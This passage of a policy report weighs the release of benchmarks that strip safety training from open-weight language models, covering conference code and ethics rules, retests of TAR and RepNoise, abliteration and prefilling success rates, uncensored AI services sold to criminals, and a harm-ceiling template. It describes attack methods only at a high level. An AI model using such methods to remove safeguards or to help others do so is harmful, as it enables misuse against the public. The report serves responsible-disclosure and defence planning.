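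A long embargo to protect an open-weight developer would mainly keep other researchers from testing defences. The developer can still change its next model, though, so the maintainer should offer it the attack privately and ask whether a release is close. If it is, a delay of a few weeks gives the developer time to run the attack before anyone else has the new weights. Current defences do poorly, so the developer may not find a safeguard that survives, but it could still remove hazardous material from the training data, postpone the release or keep the model closed. If no release is planned, a short courtesy notice is enough.

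## Conference rules: sharing research code and justifying its risks

Most tampering research appears at academic conferences, some of which now reject papers whose authors keep code private without a good reason. Many conferences also ask authors to consider how people might misuse their work. These demands can conflict for a tampering benchmark, because the code that reviewers want to inspect also strips a model's safeguards.

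### USENIX Security's current rules

The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading computer security conferences, requires every paper to have an Open Science appendix, according to the preliminary call for papers for its August 2027 meeting. The appendix must list the code, data, models and other artifacts that reviewers need to evaluate the paper's main claims, with anonymous links to them. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload everything, and can't change it afterwards. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors must release every artifact that can be public, and a separate committee checks that they have.

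USENIX accepts that some artifacts have to stay private for reasons such as licensing restrictions, "adversarial risk" and harm to the people studied. Even then, it wants authors to show the artifacts to reviewers in confidence if they can. Researchers submitting a tampering paper could therefore let reviewers run an attack that nobody else receives. METR seems to have had less access than this when it reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests.

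USENIX has loosened its ethics rules. For the 2026 meeting, it required an ethics appendix of up to a page, and authors had to attest that their plans after publication were also ethical. For 2027, the appendix is only "strongly encouraged". Reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper and can ask for more information, and the chairs and programme committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds. But authors who withhold attack code must explain why, while those who publish it don't have to discuss misuse when they submit.

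USENIX still recommends its 2026 ethics guidelines, which are more useful to a benchmark maintainer than the new call. Under them, authors identify everyone the work might affect, describe the harms they have and haven't reduced, and justify the decision to publish separately from the decision to do the research. USENIX warns that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. It also rejects the argument that a procedure is acceptable because earlier researchers used it, so a maintainer who automates a known attack would have to assess the automated version rather than rely on the paper that introduced the method.

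### When authors may withhold code

In 2026 the security exception was narrower. Authors could withhold artifacts "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". This works for ordinary software flaws, where authors can publish once there is a patch, but it works poorly for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. An exception for "adversarial risk" has no such time limit and fits tampering code better, but USENIX doesn't explain how much risk justifies withholding artifacts.

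In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX told authors that if reviewers disagreed with their reason for withholding something, they had to share it or have the paper rejected. Authors with a sensitive artifact still had to publish everything harmless. They could put the sensitive part in an archive such as Zenodo, which lets researchers restrict access and consider requests. This amounts to gated release, with the authors vetting requesters. The 2027 call has no equivalent sentence about overruling authors, though the chairs can reject any paper that breaks the rules.

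The 2026 rules required public artifacts to go into a permanent archive, and a GitHub repository didn't count. This is good for science, since repositories can disappear, but it is awkward for dual-use tools. Authors who have promised permanent access can't take an attack down if they later learn that people are misusing it.

### Rejected papers and shared artifacts

*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that USENIX rejected over 20% of papers in the first submission round for the 2025 conference, mainly because they lacked the newly mandatory ethics section. Over both rounds, the chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking submission rules of any kind. These rejections fell from 245 in the first round to 105 in the second, presumably because authors had learned to include the ethics section.

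These figures measure whether authors followed instructions. They don't show how many papers USENIX rejected because publishing them would have been dangerous, which is the number a benchmark maintainer would want. Hantke and colleagues recommend that conferences publish anonymised ethics rejections so researchers can see where the limits are.

Sharing rules may have changed where authors put their code more than whether they release it. *USENIX Security*, a page of statistics on the conference's artifacts, lists 142 artifacts that earned the "available" badge in 2024 and 394 in 2025, when the badge became compulsory. But many authors may already have been sharing code without applying for a badge. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading security conferences for links to artifacts. They found that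 sharing had risen steadily since 2000. Recent policy changes did not consistently bring further increases, but they did coincide with a move to more stable hosting.

### NeurIPS

Most tampering papers go to machine-learning conferences instead. USENIX accepts work on attacks against models only if it matters to the wider field of systems security. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues presented their refusal-direction paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

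NeurIPS tells authors in its 2026 handbook to consider foreseeable misuse. Models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the owner's disclosure procedure. NeurIPS also tells authors to make code, weights and training settings accessible so that others can scrutinise the work. The advice on misuse and the advice on access both apply to a model stripped of its safety training, and NeurIPS doesn't say which takes priority.

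NeurIPS authors must complete a checklist that covers societal impact, but they don't need a separate section on it. For ordinary papers, NeurIPS encourages sharing code but doesn't require it. The rules are stricter in the Evaluations and Datasets track, which best fits a tampering benchmark. That track requires code at submission if the main contribution is a benchmark suite or software tool, and wants the code of every accepted paper to be public by the final deadline. Its call for papers makes no exception for code that could be misused.

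NeurIPS's instructions to that track's reviewers are slightly more flexible. Reviewers should reject a tool without code unless the authors give "a convincing justification". The instructions explicitly allow authors to restrict access to datasets in rare cases for ethical or public-interest reasons, provided they use an established and efficient way of checking applicants. A maintainer could therefore cite the rules to put harmful training examples behind an application form, but would have to rely on the reviewers' discretion to do the same with attack code. The explicit exception would be more useful for the code in a release like the Safety Gap Toolkit, because that code is more dangerous than the questions.

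In 2026, NeurIPS also began requiring authors to provide machine-readable information on how they made each dataset and what its limitations are. Reviewers check that this information covers intended uses and social impact. The requirement should help people judge a file of harmful requests, but it applies to data, not programs.

Ethics specialists see only some of the papers. Reviewers in the track should flag a paper if it raises an ethical issue that they don't feel able to judge or suggest a remedy for themselves. A reviewer who is confident that attack code is harmless therefore has no reason to flag it. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, mostly over two weeks in July. Ethics reviewers can recommend changes but can't reject papers. The programme chairs can, but rarely do.

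### ICML, ICLR and KDD

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has required an impact statement since 2024. For papers with no unusual consequences, it supplies a stock sentence saying that none of the possible effects on society needs highlighting. That sentence is reasonable for a paper on faster matrix multiplication but would be inadequate for one on a tampering attack, and reviewers have to catch such misuse. ICML encourages authors to submit code but doesn't generally require it.

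ICLR authors must follow a code of ethics that includes avoiding harm. The conference encourages a short ethics statement where appropriate, and a separate statement on how others can reproduce the work, but in recent years has required neither.

KDD, where Hossain and colleagues presented TamperBench, has long encouraged authors to publish data and code. The ethics text in its recent calls for papers mostly covers the proper use of data and the consent of research subjects. A benchmark that attacks downloaded models raises few concerns of either kind, so they could satisfy KDD without considering who else might run the code.

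### Attempts at common norms

In 2012, the Menlo Report adapted research ethics to computing and gave security researchers a shared set of principles. Hantke and colleagues found that the leading security conferences didn't mention the report in their calls for papers until 2022, and some of the people they interviewed thought it was too vague to act on.

In machine learning, the best-known attempt came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. It took up the subject after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2021 it published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations. The Partnership asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and to normalize discussing them. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier and to praise staff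 who identify bad ones. It asked conferences and journals to make engagement with consequences part of peer review and to set up a separate review process for risky papers.

NeurIPS now does something like the last of these. It required a broader-impact statement in 2020 and replaced it with the checklist a year later. The Partnership's advice to start early is probably the most valuable part for benchmarks, because a team can still design its artifacts so that the hazardous ones are easy to separate. But the six recommendations concern process, and none sets a level of risk at which a researcher should keep code private.

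Hantke and colleagues want the four leading security conferences to agree on shared policies, and have started a public wiki for discussing them. Their interviewees liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four but doubted that anyone could staff or fund it.

### What authors gain from release

Researchers have good career reasons to publish code. USENIX gives artifacts badges for being available, working and reproducing the paper's results, and gives awards to outstanding ones. The *USENIX Security* statistics page ranks authors and institutions by artifact score. *Decade-long Utilization Patterns of ICSE Technical Papers and Associated Artifacts* (2024) cites earlier software-engineering research which found that papers that link to artifacts also tend to get more citations. This may be because better papers are more likely to come with code, but authors deciding whether to share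 will still notice the pattern.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that evaluators check whether an artifact works, not whether a stranger can safely run it, so the badges don't measure safety. For attack code, the two goals can conflict, because an attack that installs cleanly and succeeds every time is better for reproducibility but also more useful to someone with no experience training models.

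Researchers get no badge for sensibly withholding material. Hantke and colleagues suggested a badge for thorough ethical reasoning, but their interviewees rated the idea only 2.45 out of 5 on average, and many thought ethics too subjective for clear criteria. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* makes the more practical suggestion that authors declare which kinds of openness they have provided and why they left out the others.

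Writing about risk, by contrast, takes little effort. The Safety Gap Toolkit's two-sentence impact statement doesn't mention misuse. Longer statements are often inadequate too. In the 1,154 papers that top security conferences published in 2024, authors who discussed ethics focused on board approval, protecting human subjects and disclosing flaws, and seldom weighed harms against benefits. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied ethics text from other papers or had a language model write it.

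The statements still have some value. More than half of the 20 people interviewed said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that many authors neglect ethics because they haven't noticed the implications of their work, and a compulsory section at least makes them look for those implications. But an author can reflect sincerely and still never estimate how many more people could remove a model's safeguards once the code is released.

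### The case against stricter review

The most obvious drawback is delay, though conferences can limit it. The main NeurIPS ethics review in 2026 ended two days before authors received their ordinary reviews, so it needn't have held up the decisions in September. Finding enough reviewers is harder. Submissions to the leading security conferences have more than doubled since 2020, and one of the senior researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed described recruitment as "a mess". Two others doubted that the extra work was worthwhile, since few papers had ever raised serious concerns.

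Reviewers' ethical judgements also vary. One interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Half the interviewees complained that the guidelines change every year. If reviewers can't agree on ethics in familiar areas of security, they will probably disagree more about tampering attacks, where the harm is indirect and hard to measure. A team whose benchmark is rejected might submit it elsewhere, but other researchers would have lost months in which they could have used it.

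Strict review would probably favour well-connected groups too. Junior interviewees said they had little idea how ethics committees work, and another interviewee said organisers choose committee members whom they know to have worked on the ethics of earlier papers. Researchers at a large laboratory can ask colleagues who have served on such a committee what counts as a convincing reason to withhold or release code, while a student at a small university has only the published rules. Gated release adds to the imbalance if authors approve people they know and ignore requests from strangers.

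These are good reasons to keep the process light and publish past decisions, but not to skip the question of misuse. A reviewer doesn't need a new committee or a longer form to ask what a benchmark adds to existing public attacks.

A more basic problem is that conferences usually judge the work too late. Both USENIX and NeurIPS let authors post papers online before review finishes, and neither can take back code that people have already downloaded. For example, anyone could download TamperBench's code more than two months before KDD met.

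## What the cases show about benefit and added risk

Conference review usually comes too late to stop a release, so maintainers have to weigh the benefit and added risk of releasing themselves, and their best evidence is earlier releases.

| Case | What came out | What was already public | Who could fix the flaw | Who could observe misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperBench | Nine attacks, a settings search, scoring | The method behind every attack | Nobody, once people had the weights | Nobody |
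| WMDP | Screened questions with answers; biology texts on request | The research papers behind the biology questions | Developers, before releasing a model | SecureBio saw who requested the texts, not how they used them |
| Safety Gap Toolkit, by Dombrowski and colleagues | Two attacks and 1,111 questions without answers | Both kinds of attack | Nobody, once people had the weights | Nobody |
| Refusal-direction paper | A method and its code | Fine-tuning attacks and some steering attacks | Developers, in later models and only partly | Hosting sites, for uploaded models only |
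| Heretic | An automatic tool | The paper and at least six other programs | Developers, in later models and only partly | Hosting sites, for uploaded models only |
| gpt-oss tests, by Wallace and colleagues | Scores and an outline of the method | Open-weight models of similar ability | OpenAI, before release | OpenAI, which kept the altered weights |
| Jailbreak-tuning | A benchmarking toolkit | FAR.AI's early findings | Operators of fine-tuning services | The same operators, on their own services |
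| Metasploit | A growing collection of exploits | Varied from exploit to exploit | Software makers | Victims and security companies |
| Cobalt Strike | A licensed intrusion tool | Free tools such as Metasploit | Hosting companies, by disabling servers | Investigators, who could find the servers |
| ProxyLogon exploit | Faulty code that others repaired | A patch, and attacks in progress | Server owners, by installing the patch | Victims and Microsoft |

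In the computer-security cases, somebody could usually limit the damage or trace the attack. That is rarely possible once someone has downloaded a model's weights, so the benefit of a tampering benchmark has to come mainly from helping developers learn, in time for the next model, which defences work.

### The precedent of AutoAttack

The best evidence that public attacks produce this kind of knowledge comes from image classification, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2020 researchers had proposed many defences against these attacks, and other researchers had broken most of them.

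Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed weak testing for making defences look stronger than they were. Most people who designed defences relied on one popular attack, which could fail badly if they chose its settings poorly. Croce and Hein combined four different attacks into a program called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. A defence fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

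For 48 of 49 defended classifiers from recent papers, accuracy under the attack was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and more than 30 points for eight. One classifier fell from a reported 64% to zero. In the one exception, the two figures were almost identical, and the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation. A 2018 method that simply trains the classifier on attacked pictures held up better than several defences with supposedly record-breaking results.

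AutoAttack then became a common standard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it for a public ranking of more than 120 models. It also invites attacks tailored to a particular defence, because developers might otherwise build defences that survive AutoAttack and little else. If a tampering benchmark has a fixed list of attacks, developers could likewise build defences that survive little beyond that list.

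This precedent is better evidence that releasing attacks is useful than that it carries little risk. Most of the classifiers sorted small pictures of objects or handwritten digits, so a person who downloaded AutoAttack gained little they could misuse. A successful tampering attack, by contrast, gives its user a working language model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Croce and Hein also depended on other people sharing their models and code. They used public models where they could, obtained some from the inventors, and retrained others from released code. Several inventors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code.

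### Two durable safeguards, retested

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first posted in December 2024) did something similar for language models. It covers two defences whose inventors had claimed lasting protection. Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's internal response to harmful material towards random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The inventors of Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of hostile training and reported tests against 28 attacks.

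Qi and colleagues used the inventors' own weights, code and data, and repeated each attack five times with random variation between runs. For RepNoise, the attacker's best run often left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that the inventors had reported as total or partial failures. The attacker's best run of each raised the hazardous biology score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The inventors' figures fell within the range of the five runs, so their results were real but lucky. An attacker who fails can try again, so the attacker's best of several runs is the right measure.

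The averages were also misleading. Of the 28 attacks used to test TAR, 20 were variations on training with one dataset. Only two used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute and that TAR's developers had found could defeat the defence. A real attacker would have chosen those two, but they barely affected the average.

Qi and colleagues also trained the TAR model on biology text it was supposed to retain. The model's score on the hazardous questions largely recovered, so the defence had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

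Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues later added a note to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the paper that introduced TAR, explaining what had gone wrong. Some hazardous material had got into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, leaving a weakness that anyone could exploit by formatting the questions differently. Cleaning the data and retraining removed the weakness. They also found that a common software library had not been applying their random seeds, the numbers that control chance variation, so their tests had reused orderings of the data from training. After they fixed this, the defence held consistently for 500 steps but gave variable results by 1,000. Qi and colleagues found that the retrained model had become too cautious with harmless biology questions.

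*Representation Noising* (2024) had given some warning in an appendix, which describes a stronger attack that defeats its method, RepNoise, and reports that the results depend heavily on the random seed. Few people choosing a defence would read the appendix.

The defended weights were the most useful thing both teams of inventors had shared. Without them, Qi and colleagues would have had to rebuild each defence, and the inventors could have blamed any failure on the rebuilding. The inventors' attack code was useful more narrowly, because rerunning it showed that chance alone could change the result. But Qi and colleagues also wrote their own version of the attacks with a standard public training program, and that version generally worked better. This case is therefore a stronger argument for releasing defended models than for releasing attacks.

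### What the 2026 studies depended on

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a newer defence called SEAM, which is meant to make harmful training ruin a model's general abilities. They attacked the models without training them, using abliteration (the steering attack behind Heretic) and prefilling (in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply). On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. On another set, the rate rose from 0% to 96% against SEAM and from 4% to 62% against TAR.

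These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because a request counted as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the attack worked. But ten versions chosen in advance achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained both defences themselves. They used TAR to protect refusals, for which its inventors had claimed only a marginal benefit, so the result for SEAM is more damaging.

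They needed only published descriptions of the attacks and defences and public lists of prompts, not defended weights from the inventors or a new attack program. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML paper, reaches a similar conclusion with three other models, again using known kinds of attack that involve no training.

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence that simulates abliteration during training. On a small Gemma model, it cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 11%. Combining the defence with TAR gave some protection against both types of attack, though abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%.

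*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which trains a model against longer simulated attacks than was practical for earlier defences. After one kind of hostile training, a small Qwen model protected by PATCHER answered 18% of harmful requests, compared with 56% for the next-best method. The paper's main improvements all come from that attack. After training on a different set of harmful data, the figures on the same test were 71% and 76%. TAR did worst in every comparison. The PATCHER team published its code, so outsiders can test whether the better result holds against a determined attacker.

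Of the recent studies, Decoy Direction Optimization most clearly shows a benefit from someone else's attack code. That code, Heretic, exposed a weakness that the standard attack had largely missed.

Sharing attack code therefore helps, but in fewer ways than its supporters tend to suggest. A description of an attack was usually enough to show that a defence could fail. Shared code was more useful for making results comparable and for supplying attacks that the defence's inventor hadn't designed.

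### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose weighing such benefits against misuse by comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

They ask whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers, and whether the attacker could use it. Whether the attacker could use it depends on whether they read and understand the work, how much else they would need, and how easily they could turn defensive knowledge into an attack.

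Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders and add three more, which are how many extra people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. Publishing a software flaw usually favors defenders on these questions, because the software's maker can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. They contrast this with a weakness in physical locks that a researcher published in 2003, which let someone with an ordinary key work out a building's master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Model tampering is even harder to defend against, because the attacker controls the copy of the model being tampered with and defenders can't replace it.

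Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can use the knowledge but couldn't have found it themselves. The zone differs for each artifact. Code matters most to less capable people, since experts can work from the paper, and trained weights matter most to people who can't afford the training. Heretic, for example, extended the zone to people who can't program.

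Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They deliberately left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny, so a release that harms security might still be worthwhile.

One of Shevlane and Dafoe's recommendations conflicts with the usual idea of added risk. Researchers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that their own paper adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good answer to the first argument, which anyone could use as an excuse. It is less convincing for code that is already online, since withholding a second copy won't remove the first, but it still guards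 against risk building up gradually from many small releases.

### Evidence of criminal use

Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are easy to find on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, worries that nearly the best AI capability is now available to anyone "with no guardrails". The number of these models is evidence of supply and interest, but it doesn't show that anyone has used them to commit crimes.

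There is also a market for uncensored AI services. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service for sale, called Luciferus, that can generate malware. Sophos warns in *Devil's advocate?* that such services lower the technical barrier to cybercrime. The sale of Luciferus is good evidence that sellers expect criminals to pay for a model that doesn't refuse.

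The existence of an "uncensored" AI service is weak evidence about tampering, because the service need not use an altered open-weight model. Kriminal.ai advertised itself to criminals as having no filters or guardrails, took payment in cryptocurrency and offered five price levels. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that ThreatDown researchers found it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a closed commercial model. Withholding every tampering benchmark would not have affected that business.

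Documented crimes that depended on an altered open-weight model are hard to find. This is only slightly reassuring, because investigators could seldom tell whether a crime involved one.

### The trial with biology novices

Removing a model's refusals matters only to the extent that the model then gives useful help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that help in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

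Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further before stopping. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

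The trial is a useful corrective to exam scores, but it doesn't show that AI help is harmless. It had only nine completions in total, so it could easily have missed a sizeable effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

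The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. It used commercial models from 2025 without safety classifiers, rather than altered open-weight models, so it measured the value of AI help and not the effect of removing a safeguard.

The result is also going out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only four months older on AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States. The gap between open and closed models surely varies by subject, and it may not be four months in biology. But if it is anywhere near that, people can now download models at least as capable as the ones in the trial. A maintainer shouldn't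 rely mainly on a null result from mid-2025 to conclude that stripping a model released at the end of 2026 is safe.

### Can a coding agent rebuild withheld code?

Withholding an attack program delays only people who can't write one. Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs) may be making that group much smaller. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that tamper resistance mostly just raises costs for an attacker who has a model that can do the engineering.

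There is little direct evidence on how reliably agents can rebuild tampering attacks, but the earlier cases make that argument plausible. Weidmann wrote Heretic from scratch, and Qi and colleagues improved on the inventors' attacks with a standard training program. An agent working from a clear paper could probably do much of the same work, including the tedious task of trying one group of settings after another. A company's hosted agent might refuse, but an attacker could use an open-weight agent whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

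An agent can't recover what the researchers never published, such as OpenAI's private biology data. But keeping code private while publishing a full recipe probably gains little time, so maintainers have little reason to count it as a strong safeguard.

When agents can easily rebuild an attack, the case for releasing it is also weaker, because researchers can use agents too. Some of the case remains, because if ten teams have agents write ten versions of an attack, their tests won't be comparable, which is the problem TamperBench was meant to fix. Qi and colleagues found that seemingly minor differences between two versions could change whether a defence appeared to work.

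### An added-risk calculation

An invented example shows how benefit and risk can rise together. Suppose 1,000 people a year would use a piece of attack code, and 1% of them are hostile. If *N* is the number of users, *h* is the hostile share, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of stripping the model before and after the release, then

added hostile successes = *N* × *h* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose a tidier version of a well-known attack raises the success rate from 60% to 63%. Releasing it would add 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.3 hostile successes a year. If a new attack on a defence that had held raises the rate from 5% to 80%, releasing it would add 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.75, or 7.5 a year, 25 times as many.

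The new attack is also far more useful to defenders. A developer learns almost nothing from a rise of three points, but a rise of 75 points is a reason to stop relying on the defence. The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ measures both how wrong people were about the defence and how much the attack helps someone hostile, so a maintainer can't assume that the attack most useful to defenders is safe to publish.

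A hostile success here means that a malicious user has stripped a model of its safeguards, whether or not they go on to commit a crime with it. If one in a hundred of these successes led to serious harm, the new attack would add 0.075 serious harms a year, or about one every 13 years. That fraction is the least certain number in the calculation, and it probably rises as models improve. It also doesn't measure how bad each harm would be.

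The number of users may also change, which a maintainer who compares only success rates would miss. Suppose the tidier attack is convenient enough to attract 10,000 people instead of 1,000, with the same hostile share. Hostile successes would then rise from 6 a year (10 people at 60%) to 63 (100 people at 63%), even though researchers learned almost nothing from the attack. Heretic's spread suggests that this is a practical concern.

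An attack can be informative and still add very little risk. Qi and colleagues broke TAR on a version of Llama 3 that anyone could already download without the defence. A hostile user did not need to defeat TAR, so the true starting point for that user was close to 100%, rather than 5%. The full 7.5 applies when a developer has released a capable model only in its defended form and the new attack is the first that works on it.

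## What a harm ceiling should say before release

The added-risk calculation uses facts that a maintainer can check, such as whether stripped copies of a model are already public, and guesses, such as how many users are hostile. In a harm ceiling, the maintainer writes down both, along with the most harm they are prepared to add. Two pages kept with the code would be enough, as long as the maintainer writes them before release.

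No law or official guideline requires a benchmark maintainer to write a harm ceiling. The nearest published sources deal with companies that develop models, scientists who hold data on viruses, and people who make images of child abuse. A maintainer has to work out how each source applies to a benchmark.

### What the published sources require

NIST, the US standards agency, has the most general guidance. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is voluntary and mainly addresses companies that develop large general-purpose models. NIST released it as a second draft in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, and doesn't appear to have produced a final version. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news story updated in March 2026, still calls it a draft.

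NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles", which set out who might misuse a model, for what task, how the model would help and how harm would follow. Developers then estimate how much risk the model adds beyond existing tools. They can allow a "margin of safety" in case the real risk is higher than the estimate, with a wider margin for harms that are more severe or less certain.

NIST also tells developers to allow for information that may become public about how to bypass their safeguards. A tampering benchmark is that kind of information, but the advice is for the model's developer, not the person publishing the attack. NIST suggests that academics look at several parts of the guide, but using it to limit a benchmark's artifacts still goes beyond what NIST wrote.

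AI companies set capability thresholds as policies for their own models. OpenAI, for example, judged gpt-oss against its High level and did not share the exact criteria even with METR. Companies define their thresholds differently and can revise them, so a maintainer who cites one should check the current text and give the company, version and date.

Casper and colleagues note that closed-model developers reported in 2025 that they were approaching critical thresholds, and that estimates put open-weight models six to 12 months behind. If those estimates were right, the best open-weight models have by now reached the level those developers reported. But a company's threshold places no duty on an outsider who publishes an attack.

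Biosecurity researchers have more detailed proposals about data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that could train AI models, with tighter controls at each level. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous.

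Part of their evidence is an experiment that resembles a fine-tuning attack. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. When researchers trained it further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting their sequences. Data can therefore be what an attacker lacks, even when the training method is ordinary.

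The levels are still a proposal. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) argued for them in the journal Science, and in September a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still described them as proposed. More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls in general, but not necessarily these categories. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, says how broad the controls need to be is an open question. The proposal covers newly created data about pathogens. It would not restrict a list of requests that a chatbot should refuse, or a collection of papers that anyone can already read.

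British law is the only one of these sources with criminal penalties. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years, and the offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad. The offence was not yet in force in the official text of August 2026. Ministers will set the start date under section 255 but don't appear to have chosen one.

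According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. General code for removing a language model's refusals therefore seems to fall outside it. But the offence does not explicitly require the tool to be "primarily" for crime, whereas Article 6 of the Budapest Convention does. The offence also has no general exception for research. A researcher could argue that the work was for preventing crime, but would have to prove it.

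Under a separate part of the Act, the government has been able since 29 June 2026 to make regulations that protect approved testers from prosecution, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, says the purpose is to strengthen safeguards against criminal misuse of AI. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* states that Parliament must approve the regulations, and Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a promise of "rigorous oversight". A maintainer can't rely on this defence until the regulations exist. Even once they do, permission to test a model privately probably won't extend to publishing the tool that altered it.

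### What to write in each entry

The document should open with the limit, worded so that an outsider could identify a file that breaks it. For example, it could say "Nothing here will be the first public means of stripping a model" rather than "We will release responsibly," which is too vague to check a file against.

The list of supported models should name the exact versions the team has tested and state the most dangerous thing each can do once its safeguards are removed, because the benchmark produces models in that state. OpenAI published this kind of result for gpt-oss, but most developers don't. If nobody has run this test on a version, its entry should read "untested", not "below the threshold". A cap on the number of parameters is convenient, but NIST warns that size is an imprecise guide to ability, and a small model from 2027 may be more capable than a large one from 2025.

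Some domains should be excluded outright, most clearly child abuse material, including text. Possessing written advice on abusing children is already an offence in parts of the UK, so a team that saved a stripped model's answers on the subject could be breaking the law even if it made no images. In other domains, a team can keep the subject and drop the worst material, as WMDP did by screening its questions. A benchmark for biological models could exclude data at Biosecurity Data Level 1 and above. For a language-model benchmark, expert-checked answers are probably a bigger concern than virus data.

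The artifact list should include what the team is withholding as well as what it is releasing. This lets readers judge the decision, and it makes an accidental upload less likely because everyone on the team knows which files are private. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, 2026) also treats code, training data and weights separately. But for a biological model, code alone gives away fairly little, since the user still needs data and computing power to train it. Tampering code works on a model that somebody else has already trained and put online, so the code may be nearly all an attacker needs.

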